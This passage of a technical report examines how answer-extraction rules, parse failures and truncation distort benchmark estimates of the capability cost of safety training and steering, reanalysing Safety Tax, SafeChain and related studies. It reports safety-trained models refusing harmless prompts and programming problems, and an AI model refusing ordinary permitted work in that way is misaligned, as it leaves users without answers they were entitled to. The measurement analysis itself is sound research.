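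Hard questions tend to need longer answers, which are more likely to hit the token limit, so failures may be concentrated on questions that the model would have got wrong anyway. The exact formula uses only the failure rate on solved questions, written here as f_s:

measured accuracy = a(1 − f_s)

Suppose again that the model solves 75% of the questions and 20% of its outputs are unreadable, but now 10% of the outputs on solved questions are unreadable and 50% of those on unsolved ones. The score is then 67.5% instead of 60%, and the false loss relative to the original 73.5% shrinks from 13.5 points to 6. The score would be the correct 75% if every unreadable output fell on an unsolved question, and 55% if every one fell on a solved question.

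Excluding unreadable outputs from the calculation is therefore not a safe fix. It gives the true accuracy when failures are unrelated to correctness, since 60 correct answers out of 80 readable ones is 75%. In the uneven example, it gives 67.5 out of 80, or 84.4%, so a model whose ability hasn't changed seems to have gained more than 9 points.

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) ran 36 models on 15 benchmarks. Their prompts contained no solved examples, only an instruction to end with a line consisting of "Final answer:" and the answer. A standard extraction program marked the outputs, and so did a language model that read each output in full and agreed with human checkers 97.5% of the time. The table shows how many points higher or lower the program's scores were than the language model's. Mathematics covers five benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH and AIME,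 and multiple choice covers six, including MMLU and GPQA.

| Model | Mathematics: no answer found | Mathematics: answer found, wrongly compared | Multiple choice: no answer found | Multiple choice: answer found, wrongly compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | −0.8 | −4.6 | −0.9 | −22.3 |
| Llama-3 70B | −29.0 | −1.4 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.1 | −9.7 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Qwen-3 8B | −7.9 | −7.3 | −0.6 | −6.3 |
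| Qwen-3 32B | −2.6 | −7.7 | −0.5 | −23.3 |

On mathematics, the program found no answer in over 60% of Llama-3 70B's outputs and in around 20% of Qwen-3 32B's. On multiple choice, this failure rate was often close to zero for medium-sized and large models.

Dividing the points lost by the failure rate gives the fraction of unreadable outputs that contained a correct answer. For Llama-3 70B, that fraction was a little under half, so the model often solved the problem but gave the answer in the wrong format. For Qwen-3 32B, it was only about one in eight. Most of Qwen's failures must have been on problems it hadn't solved, perhaps because long attempts at hard problems hit the 2,048-token limit. If Qwen solved 75% of the problems, the a(1 − f) formula would predict a loss of 15 points instead of 2.6.

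A low rate of parse failures doesn't guarantee a fair score either. The program found an answer in almost all of Qwen-3 32B's multiple-choice outputs, but marked so many correct answers wrong that the model lost 23 points and dropped 18 places in the ranking. It accepted only exact matches on these tests, so a few extra words beside the right option may have been enough to make it reject an answer.

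These are differences between separate models, and an intervention will usually change how a model formats its answers by less. But the two Llama models come from the same family, and parse failures alone lowered the larger one's mathematics score by 28 points more than the smaller one's.

### A score below chance that steering did not move

Extracting answers incorrectly from a model's outputs can also hide a capability loss. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski et al., 2026) lists MMLU scores for six models, each steered towards and away from three behavioural traits. Gemma 7B scored 22.0% without steering, below the 25% expected from guessing, and exactly 22.0% in all six steered settings.

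The appendix with these scores doesn't give the number of questions or the scoring rule, but the scores imply a minimum number of questions. Qwen 32B's scores include 81.1, 81.2, 81.3 and 81.4, and four different scores can be this close only if each question is worth less than 0.14 points. If the scores are plain percentages on one set of questions, the test had more than 750 questions. A model that guessed on that many would score 22.0% or less about 3% of the time at most, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the result.

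Unreadable outputs could explain the 22.0% score, since a(1 − f) gives exactly 22% for a model that guesses on every question and leaves 12% of its outputs unreadable. But steering should then have changed the score at least slightly, as it did on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where Gemma's results moved by up to 1.1 points. A constant score fits better with a model that gives the same letter every time, or a program that reads the same letter from every output. In either case, the change of 0.0 points is not evidence that Gemma kept its knowledge, because a test stuck at 22.0% would not have shown a loss.

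Qwen 7B's scores in the same table are also odd. Without steering it scored 46.1%, more than 20 points below the smaller Qwen 3B, and in one setting, steering it away from a trait called self-awareness raised its score by 12.3 points. That steering probably didn't teach the model law or chemistry. More readable answers are a likelier explanation for the gain, although the table can't confirm it.

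### Whether a format failure is a loss of usefulness

Researchers disagree about whether an answer in the wrong format should count against a model. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that following a format is an important ability, but argue that it should not distort measurements of knowledge or mathematical reasoning. Someone who asks about Janet's ducks will be happy with "$18 a day" in any sentence. A development team that interprets a 13.5-point drop as lost mathematical ability may also abandon a safeguard when one more line in the prompt could have restored the format.

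The argument for counting format failures as errors is that many model outputs go straight to another program. If that program expects a number after a fixed phrase, it can't use a correct answer that appears elsewhere. Geng and colleagues report the lenient scores as their main results, but they also describe keeping to a template as part of following instructions. Their compressed versions of Phi-3.5-mini also did worse on IFEval, a separate test of instruction following, scoring 32% against 38% for the control. The missing hash marks may therefore reflect a wider problem with following instructions that users would notice.

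That is a good reason to count format failures as a safety cost, but not as lost mathematical ability. How much they affect users depends on the kind of failure. A missing marker can stop a program from finding the answer but hardly affects a human reader. Truncation matters if users face the same limit as the benchmark. A stop string that cuts 12.25 down to 12 is the evaluator's mistake and doesn't affect users. An empty output, an endless repetition or a refusal leaves everyone without an answer. Two safety interventions could each make 20% of a model's outputs unreadable to the scorer and lower its score from 73.5% to 60%. If the first only removes the words "The answer is" and the second makes the model refuse, users of the first model still get their answers, while users of the second get none to a fifth of their questions.

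## How answer-extraction rules change the size and sign of an effect

The extraction rule affects how much a change in answer format lowers a score. Two rules applied to the same outputs can produce different estimates of the size of a capability change, and sometimes of whether it is a loss or a gain.

### Six ways to find an answer

Most evaluations use one of these rules or combine several of them.

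- *Strict marker match:* accept only a number directly after a fixed marker, such as "The answer is" or four hash marks.
- *Last number:* return the last number in the output. For GSM8K, lm-evaluation-harness calls this flexible extraction.
- *Cascade:* try several patterns in a fixed order, usually from strict to loose, and return the first match.
- *Random fallback:* if every pattern fails on a multiple-choice question, pick one of the options at random. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, describe this as standard practice.
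- *Reader model:* give the output to a second language model and ask it to copy out the final answer, or to decide whether the answer matches the reference.
- *Restated answer:* show the tested model the question and its own output again, add the word "Answer:", and take the short text that it writes next.

The table shows the results of applying five of these rules to three possible endings of an answer to the question about Janet's ducks, where the right answer is 18. The cascade tries the strict match first and uses the last number if that fails. The entries for the two methods that use a language model are likely results, since such models can make mistakes.

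| End of the output | Strict match | Last number | Cascade | Reader model | Restated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "#### 18", then a new line with "Confidence: 95%" | 18 | 95 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| "#### $18 for 9 eggs" | none | 9 | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| "That leaves 9 eggs. At $2 each, she makes", cut off by the token limit | none | 2 | 2 | none or 18 | 18 |

Only the last-number rule extracts the confidence figure as the answer. In the second output, the strict match fails because of the dollar sign after the marker, so the cascade falls back on the last number and returns the number of eggs. The third output contains no final answer, so it should get no credit. But a reader model may finish the multiplication itself, and the tested model almost certainly will if asked to restate its answer. The tested model then gets credit for an answer that no user would have seen.

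A random fallback picks an option at random when no answer can be extracted, so it can't be used on GSM8K, which has no options. On a four-option test, it turns a quarter of extraction failures into correct marks on average. If extraction fails on 20% of outputs, the model gains 5 points by chance, and the failures don't show in the results unless the evaluator counts them separately.

### A loss under one rule and a gain under another

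In the September 2026 audit in *vSkipper*, rescoring the same outputs turned a modified model's loss on GSM8K into a gain. The model was FlexiDepth, a version of Llama-3-8B that skips 8 of its 32 layers on average. The modification was meant to improve speed, not safety, but the comparison has the same form as a test of safety cost because the original and modified models answer the same 1,319 questions.

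The loss of 5.53 points came from flexible extraction, and the gain of 5.31 points from strict matching. A combined rule, which used the strict match where it found an answer and flexible extraction elsewhere, gave a loss of 3.26 points. The two simple rules fail on different models:

| | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Strict matching finds no usable answer | 271 outputs (20.5%) | 121 outputs (9.2%) |
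| Flexible extraction returns the confidence figure | 0 outputs | 38 outputs (2.9%) |

Strict matching requires four hash marks followed by a plain number. The original model often left out the marker or wrote something like "#### $21", and so lost credit for many correct answers. The modified model made these formatting errors less than half as often, so it appeared better at arithmetic. Flexible extraction avoided this problem for the original model. But the modified model sometimes added a line such as "Confidence: 95%" after its answer, which the original never did, and the rule returned 95 instead of the answer.

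These counts explain the three results almost exactly. Switching from flexible extraction to the combined rule changes the result by 2.27 points, or 30 questions. That is 79% of the 38 misread outputs, close to the modified model's accuracy of about 75%. Switching from strict matching to the combined rule changes it by 8.57 points, or 113 questions. Strict matching failed on 150 more outputs from the original model than from the modified one, and 113 is 75% of that difference. The unreadable outputs were therefore correct about as often as the others, as the a(1 − f) formula assumes.

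All three results appear too large to be noise. For a nearly identical comparison scored with the combined rule, the paper gives a 95% margin of ±2.2 points. Even if 30% of the marks flipped under strict matching, the margin would be only ±3.0 points. An evaluator who used only strict matching could have reported a statistically significant gain in mathematics for a model that had probably become worse at it.

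The combined rule is the most believable of the three, but it still makes errors. When the paper's own software ran the modified model, the strict match returned a wrong number where flexible extraction would have returned the right one in at most 0.61% of outputs. Comparing the strict and flexible rules would not reveal an output that both get wrong, such as "#### $18 for 9 eggs".

The audit mainly tested whether the paper's serving software caused any loss beyond that of the modified model. The choice of extraction rule hardly mattered for this comparison. The estimates were −0.38 points with flexible extraction, +0.15 with strict matching and −0.23 with the combined rule, each with a margin of about ±0.7. The modified model formats its answers the same way whichever software runs it, so the extraction errors cancelled. Strict matching failed on 121 outputs with each software, and the confidence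 figure caused errors in flexible extraction on 38 outputs with one and 39 with the other. The errors did not cancel between the original and the modified model, because the modification had changed how answers end.

### A replicated result that depended on the rule

Repeating an experiment with the same extraction rule does not reveal this kind of error. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* compared two ways of compressing the cache of a small model, Ouro-1.4B. The cache holds intermediate results that the model reuses as it generates text. Both methods shrank the cache to a quarter of its size. One stored every part of a given type with the same precision, and the other gave more precision to the parts where errors had done the most damage in tests.

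Under strict matching, the variable-precision method scored 3.31 points lower on 1,119 GSM8K test problems. The researchers then specified the comparison in advance and repeated it on 1,119 previously unused training problems. The method again scored lower, by a statistically significant 2.50 points.

Rescoring the saved outputs later with flexible extraction shrank the difference to 0.18 points on the test problems and to exactly zero on the training problems. The replication had protected against an unlucky choice of questions, but not against the bias of the strict extraction rule, which both rounds had used.

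Compression still lowered scores under flexible extraction. The variable-precision method scored 5.27 points below the uncompressed cache on the test problems and 3.40 points below it on the training problems. According to the paper, the margins of about ±2 points are too wide to prove the two methods equally good, and neither extraction rule checks whether the reasoning is correct.

### Changing the rule or changing the prompt

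An evaluator who finds many unreadable outputs can fix the extraction rule or ask the model more clearly for the right format. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAER*, measured the two remedies separately. They were fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B on its own solutions to GSM8K problems when their strict rule began rejecting too many outputs. In an early test with 32 problems, the rule extracted an answer from 78% of the original model's outputs and from 72%, 81% and 88% of the outputs of three fine-tuned versions. These differences are uncertain because each problem is worth about 3 percentage points. The token limit rarely caused the failures, since 25 of the 26 unreadable outputs had ended normally. Some had put the hash marks and the number together inside a box, and others had copied the placeholder from the instructions instead of filling in a number.

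The replacement rule takes the last number after the final set of hash marks or, if there are none, the last number in the whole output. Hu and colleagues tested it on 512 new problems with the unmodified model, then ran the model again with an instruction about the format added to the prompt. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 77.3% | 85.7% |
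| Prompt with format instruction | 84.6% | 85.0% |

Rescoring the same outputs from the original prompt with a new answer-extraction rule raised the score by 8.4 points (95% interval 6.1 to 10.9). The new rule gave credit for 43 answers that the old one had missed, and no answer lost credit.

The format instruction seems to raise the score by 7.2 points under the old extraction rule and lower it by 0.8 points under the new one. Most of the apparent gain came from putting answers in a form the old rule could extract, since that rule had failed on 59 of the 512 original outputs. The instruction also changed the model's final number on 80 problems, of which 27 went from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong. Rewording the prompt to fix an extraction problem therefore changes the test somewhat, while changing the extraction rule leaves the model's answers as they are.

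The new rule found a number in all 512 outputs, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy, because nearly every attempt at a word problem contains a number. Hu and colleagues had not yet finished checking the disagreements between the two rules by hand. As described, their rule takes the last number after the marker, so it would return 95 for an answer followed by "Confidence: 95%". This weakness did not matter for this model, but in the vSkipper audit the rule would have made the same mistake as flexible extraction.

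### Five rules and two related models

In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025), Jo, Lee and colleagues compared extraction rules on five models that reason at length before answering. Two of these, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek's R1-Qwen3-8B, were trained differently from the same base model, so comparing their scores is similar to comparing a model before and after an intervention. The table gives their accuracy on GSM8K.

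| Rule | Qwen3-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict match | 1.7% | 0.1% | −1.6 points |
| Flexible extraction | 19.3% | 85.1% | +65.8 |
| Format requested in the prompt | 88.6% | 85.8% | −2.8 |
| List of common answer phrases | 91.9% | 83.4% | −8.5 |
| Restated answer | 91.1% | 91.1% | 0.0 |

No one would believe the scores under strict matching, and the 19.3% for a capable model should also prompt someone to look at the outputs. The last three rows are more dangerous. All of these scores look normal, yet the difference between the models ranges from zero to 8.5 points. (The rule with a requested format uses a different prompt, so part of its result may come from changed answers.)

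On MMLU, which of the three Qwen3 models came first also depended on the rule. The 8-billion-parameter model came first under strict matching and flexible extraction, the 14-billion-parameter model with the list of answer phrases, and the 32-billion-parameter model when the models restated their answers. Jo and colleagues see the last result as a sign that restating works best, since larger models of one family usually do better. That expectation is reasonable, but it isn't an independent check of the method.

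Extraction rules for multiple-choice questions make some mistakes that rules for numeric answers do not. In one output, a rule that takes the last single capital letter recorded the C in a unit of measurement as option C. Patterns such as "B is correct" can extract the wrong answer when a question asks which statement is *not* correct, because the model may write that about an option it is ruling out.

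Differences between rules can also distort comparisons with published scores. For Qwen3-32B on MMLU-Pro, Jo and colleagues cite a public score of 79.8%. When they applied the publisher's extraction rules to their own outputs, they got 63.0%, while restated answers gave 77.0%. Because they used the publisher's rules, the 17-point gap from the public score must have another cause. Their prompts were less specific, and their 4,096-token limit may also have been tighter. An evaluator who tests only the safer model and takes the original model's score from a public ranking could mistake such a gap for a safety cost.

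### When a language model reads the answers

Using a language model to extract answers avoids most problems with markers and dollar signs. In an early example, *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied whether models reason worse when they have to answer in a machine-readable format such as JSON. To separate formatting errors from wrong answers, they had Claude 3 Haiku extract the final answers and called this a "perfect text parser". They chose Haiku from several cheap models because its extractions agreed best with those of GPT-4 Turbo, which stood in for human readers.

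Tam and colleagues concluded that unreadable outputs were not the main reason for the lower scores, and their data support this for some models. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 76.0% to 49.3% on GSM8K when it had to fill in a fixed JSON template, although only 0.13% of its JSON outputs were unreadable. On another task, its JSON outputs always put the answer before the reasoning, so the model answered without reasoning first. The resulting loss of performance would remain under any extraction rule.

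The same conclusion is doubtful for Claude 3 Haiku as a tested model. Its GSM8K score fell by 63 points, from 86.5% to 23.4%, and 60% of its JSON outputs were unreadable. If the unreadable outputs were spread evenly over solved and unsolved problems, they would account for about 52 of the 63 points. When Tam and colleagues had Haiku repair unreadable outputs from itself and from Llama 3 8B, scores in the JSON and YAML formats rose.

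More recent studies have compared model-based marking with human judgment. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found 97.5% agreement. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used a cascade of patterns, with the small model GPT-4o mini as a backup, and obtained an answer from 99.9% of outputs. A human reviewer agreed with the result on 98.7% of 1,280 items. Except on one benchmark, where the sample was random, the reviewer saw only outputs that the system had marked wrong or unreadable, so the check could reveal correct answers that had been denied credit but few wrong answers that had been given it.

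*EuroLLM-22B* (2026) tested pattern matching and a model-based judge against 1,200 human labels, 100 for each combination of three models and four benchmarks, and cited the result to justify using the judge. It measured agreement as a correlation, which shows how closely the marks follow the human labels but not whether the errors favor one of the models.

For a safety cost, that matters more than the overall error rate. Let a be the share of questions that a model answers correctly, s the probability that the reader model gives credit for a correct answer, and w the probability that it gives credit for a wrong one:

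measured accuracy = a × s + (1 − a) × w

If s and w are the same before and after the intervention, the measured change is the true change multiplied by s − w. With s at 98% and w at 2%, a true loss of 5 points is measured as 4.8. But suppose the intervention doesn't affect ability and only makes the model's answers harder to interpret, so that s falls from 98% to 93%. A model that solves 80% of the questions then seems to lose 4 points. The reader model would still agree with people on 96% of the pooled outputs from before and after the intervention, so a high pooled agreement rate doesn't rule out a false loss of this size.

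Some model-based graders do far worse. Jo and colleagues had several models grade answers to TriviaQA, the test of factual recall. The same outputs from Qwen3-32B scored 3.1% when Qwen3-32B graded them, between 47% and 50% with three other models, and 93.9% with R1-Llama-8B. Human checks showed that Qwen3-32B rejected many correct answers and that R1-Llama-8B was biased towards accepting answers. A specialized grading model, xVerify, gave four of the five tested models a score of zero. These graders were fairly small, and stronger ones may be more reliable. But a grader that accepts almost everything would show almost no safety cost even for a badly damaged model, because w is close to s, which shrinks every measured change towards zero.

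### Asking the model to restate its answer

Jo and colleagues prefer to have the tested model restate its answer, which then needs only a simple comparison with the reference. On MMLU, this raised scores by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best hand-written rule for each model. They also hand-labelled 300 outputs on which the two methods disagreed, and the restated answers matched the human labels far more often than the extracted ones did. The evidence on GSM8K is weaker, because the restated answer was correct in 16.3% of the disagreements and the extracted one in 6.1%, so in most cases neither was correct.

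The main drawback is an extra model call for every question. A much smaller model can restate the answers with little effect on most scores. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored 87.1% when it restated its own answers and 86.9% when a model with 1 billion parameters restated them. For multiple-choice questions, Nowak and colleagues use a method that needs even less computation. They ask the tested model to write out its chosen option in full, and a small language model finds the option with the most similar meaning, which adds about 3% to the computing time.

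A stronger model may add knowledge of its own when it restates another model's answers. R1-Llama-8B scored 68.8% on MMLU when it restated its own answers and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B restated them. Jo and colleagues therefore recommend using the tested model itself, but this could distort estimates of safety cost. A model trained to refuse more often might also refuse to restate its answer, or it might give an answer it had never reached. Between 2.8% and 6.8% of the outputs in their MMLU tests stopped before the reasoning was complete, and the method can produce an answer even for those. Jo and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it hides truncation that users may also face.

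### Three institutes and one unmodified model

Government evaluators have run into the same problem. In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*). All three put eight solved examples in the prompt, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Their results still differed by more than 5 points.

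The teams shared their code and output logs, read transcripts together, and traced the differences to output parsing and token limits. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the United States and 94.8% for the United Kingdom. More than 60% of the answers first counted as errors in Singapore's result were therefore not mistakes by the model. The report does not separate the effects of parsing and token limits.

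Because the model was the same each time, the true difference was zero. If the American score had come from an original model and Singapore's first score from a safer version, the apparent safety cost would have been 6.5 points. The reported standard errors, 0.5 points for the American score and 0.6 for the British one, would not have revealed the error.

In this case, three teams had tested the same model and could see that something was wrong. A researcher working alone has no second result to compare with. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a report on how the software around a model affects its safety scores, describes how a bug in the program that extracted multiple-choice answers created a false difference of 48 points on one benchmark. The scores looked normal, and the author found the error only by comparing the raw outputs with the scores they had received.

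## Two published capability costs examined closely

A reader who can't rescore the outputs behind a published table can still convert its percentages into numbers of questions and compare them with later attempts at the same experiment. *Safety Tax* is a good case for this because several teams have since reused its training data.

### The Safety Tax experiment in numbers of questions

Huang and colleagues started from s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that Muennighoff and colleagues had built on an ordinary Qwen model. They made two safer versions, each by training all of the model's weights for five passes over a different dataset of 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses. Every response in the first dataset, DirectRefusal, begins with the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The second dataset is a sample from SafeChain, whose responses reason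 at length before answering. s1.1-32B gave harmful answers to 60.4% of 1,000 other harmful questions, the SafeChain version to 30.8% and the DirectRefusal version to 0.8%.

The paper gives accuracy only in percent. The counts and error margins below were calculated for this report from the published percentages.

| Benchmark | Original model | After SafeChain | After DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|
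| AIME 2024 (30 questions) | 12 right | 9 right | 4 right |
| GPQA Diamond (198) | 116 | 102 | 70 |
| MATH-500 (500) | 458 | 437 | 244 |
| Average of the three percentages | 63.4% | 56.3% | 32.5% |

After SafeChain training, the average is 7.1 points lower. Treating the two models' scores as separate samples gives a 95% margin of about ±8.7 points, so the true change could range from a small gain to a loss of almost 16 points. Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons gives about ±6.3 points, which would make the loss barely statistically significant. The published averages aren't enough to determine which margin is right, because that depends on which questions the two models scored differently on.

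Most of this uncertainty comes from AIME, whose 30 problems supply about 84% of the variance of the difference. The three problems lost there account for almost half of the 7.1 points. If every question counts equally instead, the model's correct answers fell from 586 to 548 out of 728, a loss of 5.2 points with an unpaired margin of ±3.9. Choosing the weighting after seeing the scores makes this evidence weaker than it looks. This model's scores therefore probably did fall, but the size of the fall is uncertain, and neither margin accounts for differences between training runs or a change in how the model presents its answers.

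Huang and colleagues also tested two other reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, but only on GPQA.

| Right answers out of 198 | Original model | After SafeChain | After DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 116 | 102 | 70 |
| DeepSeek32B | 110 | 108 | 80 |
| LIMO32B | 98 | 82 | 69 |

Every safety-trained version scored lower than its original. The margin of error on each difference is about 19 questions without pairing and about 14 with Wang's rule. All three DirectRefusal losses are well outside this margin, while the SafeChain losses of 14 and 16 questions are borderline. SafeChain training also did not make LIMO32B safer, as its rate of harmful answers was 29.5% before training and 30.5% after.

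DeepSeek32B answered only two fewer questions correctly after SafeChain training. Huang and colleagues suggest that SafeChain did less damage to this model because a related DeepSeek model wrote the reasoning in SafeChain. They may be right, but a two-question drop is compatible with no true loss and also with the 14-question loss of s1.1-32B. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as any drop in reasoning performance after safety training, with no allowance for this uncertainty, so DeepSeek32B's two-question drop would count as a tax.

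### What could explain the DirectRefusal loss

For s1.1-32B, the average loss after DirectRefusal training is 30.9 points, with an unpaired margin of about ±8.0. The choice of questions can't explain a drop of that size. It is unclear how much of the drop is lost reasoning ability, because Huang and colleagues don't report parse failures, output lengths or repeated training runs. Another DirectRefusal training run would have taken only ten minutes on eight processors.

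The model may have stopped reasoning at length. All 1,000 training examples teach it to think for one sentence, and it may do the same on mathematics problems. If so, it should score about as well as the Qwen model that s1.1-32B was built from, which had no reasoning training. It comes close on two benchmarks, with the DirectRefusal version solving 4 AIME problems and 70 GPQA questions, compared with 5 and 80 for the Qwen model. DeepSeek32B, which came from a closely related Qwen model, also got 80 GPQA questions right after DirectRefusal training. Shortened reasoning would be a real loss for users, though a developer could perhaps reverse it by making the model think longer.

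This explanation fits MATH-500 less well. The DirectRefusal version solved 244 problems and the Qwen model 326, so something else probably accounts for the difference of about 80. One possibility is that the marking program could not read some correct answers. The Qwen score is also suspiciously low, 19 points below the one Muennighoff and colleagues list for the same model. If the program missed correct answers that did not follow long reasoning, both scores would be too low, while the original s1.1-32B's score of 458 would be unaffected. To explain the whole drop from 458 to 244, the program would have had to miss 47% of the DirectRefusal version's correct answers. That is a high rate, but Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found a model for which their program failed on more than 60% of mathematics outputs.

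Refusals are another candidate, with some evidence from later work. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, s1.1-7B, on DirectRefusal. The model then responded properly to only about half of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Mathematics problems rarely sound dangerous, so this is indirect evidence at best.

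### The same training a second time

Xie and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the original paper, also repeated the training of s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal. They used the same number of passes and learning rate, and again updated all the weights.

| Right answers | Huang and colleagues: before → after | Xie and colleagues: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30) | 12 → 4 | 8 → 6 |
| GPQA Diamond (198) | 116 → 70 | 119 → 70 |
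| MATH-500 (500) | 458 → 244 | 463 → 372 |
| Average loss | 30.9 points | 16.5 points |

The GPQA loss is almost the same in both studies, which makes it the most credible part of the original result. But the MATH-500 loss shrinks from 43 points to 18. The two DirectRefusal models differ by 128 questions on that benchmark, and sampling error would explain only about 29. A different random seed or differences in marking could have caused this, and nobody has separated these causes. Both teams used lm-evaluation-harness, but Xie and colleagues specify GPT-4o mini to judge answers and a limit of 5,000 tokens.

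Before any safety training, s1.1-32B also scored differently on AIME in the two studies, solving 12 problems in one and 8 in the other. That gap of four problems is larger than the three it seemed to lose through SafeChain training.

On GSM8K, a set of school word problems that the first study left out, the retrained model fell from 94.1% to 58.1%. It lost twice as many points there as on MATH-500's competition problems. A decline in mathematical ability would be unlikely to hurt performance more on the easier problems, so much of this loss more likely came from refusals, skipped reasoning or unreadable answers.

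Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, removed several of these doubts. They trained three DeepSeek reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on DirectRefusal, sampled eight answers to every question, and allowed more than 32,000 tokens per answer. They used a language model to judge the AIME answers and extended the GPQA extraction rule to cover more answer formats. Fine-tuning all the weights still reduced reasoning accuracy, so truncation and a narrow extraction rule do not fully explain the loss from DirectRefusal. They also note that the fully fine-tuned models often refused to answer programming problems, so refusals explain part of the loss.

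Their main finding is that LoRA made the models about as safe as full training did on the same DirectRefusal data, while keeping their reasoning scores close to the original. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds a small number of new ones. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, Kim and colleagues (2026) got a similar result for DeepSeek32B with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that uses less memory. Harmful responses fell from 82.5% to 6.7%, while average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark went from 76.0% to 75.7%. They did not test GPQA, where Huang and colleagues had found this model's 15-point loss.

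Light training can still reduce capability. In the same study, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost 16.8 points on average, mostly because its score on the programming test HumanEval fell from 77.4% to 31.1%. Light training can also do little to improve safety. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal with QLoRA, its reasoning scores held up, but its scores on three safety tests did not change.

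Together, these studies support the claim that training all of a model's weights on bare refusals reduces its capabilities. They don't support the conclusion in *Safety Tax* that the trade-off between safety and capability seems unavoidable, because the size of the loss varies so much with the training method and the model.

### Why the SafeChain paper found gains

Huang and colleagues present their SafeChain result as contradicting the paper that introduced the dataset. That paper, *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), reported that training on the dataset made two DeepSeek models safer, preserved their performance on six reasoning benchmarks and could even improve it.

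The two experiments are less comparable than their shared name suggests. Jiang and colleagues trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on 40,000 examples, 55% of them harmless requests with helpful, reasoned answers. Huang and colleagues trained 32-billion-parameter models on 1,000 examples, all of them harmful requests. A model that is still trained on helpful reasoning during safety training might well retain more of that ability. Only two benchmarks appear in both papers, and the results on one of them, MATH-500, hardly conflict, with changes of +0.2 and −3.4 points in the original paper and −4.2 in *Safety Tax*.

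The comparison with In and colleagues is closer because they trained the same two models on the full SafeChain dataset, though they used QLoRA. Both teams generated answers by always choosing the most probable next token. The table shows percent accuracy before and after training.

| Benchmark | 7B model, Jiang and colleagues | 7B model, In and colleagues | 8B model, Jiang and colleagues | 8B model, In and colleagues |
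|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.0 → 79.5 | 85.1 → 86.0 | 74.1 → 74.1 | 70.2 → 72.0 |
| MATH-500 | 83.4 → 83.6 | 84.6 → 80.6 | 86.6 → 83.2 | 72.4 → 71.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0 → 33.3 | 43.3 → 16.7 | 16.7 → 43.3 | 23.3 → 16.7 |
| HumanEval | 39.0 → 63.4 | 77.4 → 64.6 | 45.1 → 54.9 | 66.5 → 66.5 |

The most striking gain in the original paper is the 8-billion-parameter model's rise on AIME, from 5 problems to 13. The rise slightly exceeds the unpaired margin of ±22 points, but it is the largest of the eight mathematics and programming changes in the table's two Jiang columns, and among that many changes, one will often exceed the margin by chance. When another team repeated the work in the second study, the same model fell from 7 problems to 5, so the original gain is poor evidence that safety training improved the model's mathematics.

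The 7-billion-parameter model's 24-point gain on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, is much too large to be sampling error. The two studies report similar scores for the trained model, 63.4% and 64.6%, but very different scores for the original, 39.0% and 77.4%. Whether SafeChain seems to help or hurt programming therefore depends almost entirely on how well the evaluation of the original model worked.

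Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that the evaluation software caused the low starting score. The program they adapted for HumanEval wrote the first sentence of each response, which announced a finished Python script. A reasoning model continuing from there skips its thinking and writes code immediately. This would hurt the original model most, because it depends on thinking first.

Another result in the SafeChain paper fits this suspicion. Jiang and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on GPT-3.5's replies to the same requests, and these replies contained no long reasoning. The trained model's HumanEval score rose by 23 points, almost as much as with SafeChain, while its score on LiveCodeBench, another programming test, fell from 39.3% to 14.5%. Short chat replies are unlikely to teach programming, and a real improvement would hardly have come with such a large loss on the other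 test.

The starting scores may be too low in math as well as programming. *AdvChain* (2025) lists the original 7-billion-parameter model at 92.8% on MATH-500 and 51.3% on AIME, about 9 and 11 points above the scores in the SafeChain paper. If the original model's score is too low, a damaged version can appear to have kept its ability.

### A steering study that corrected its own marking

The second published cost comes from *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, September 2026). Bhandari and Wade found an extraction error in their own data and rescored everything. They steered models towards a more positive or negative tone, or towards longer or shorter answers. These are not safety interventions, but developers can steer refusals with the same technique, and the measurement problems are the same.

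Their question was whether steering costs more capability in a compressed model. They used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters at the usual 16-bit precision and in two compressed forms, INT8 (8 bits per weight) and NF4 (4 bits). Equal steering strength can have unequal effects on different models, so they first found the strength at which each model's tone had shifted by a set fraction of its maximum, usually half. They then compared GSM8K accuracy with and without steering at that strength:

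extra cost of compression = (accuracy lost through steering, compressed) − (accuracy lost through steering, 16-bit)

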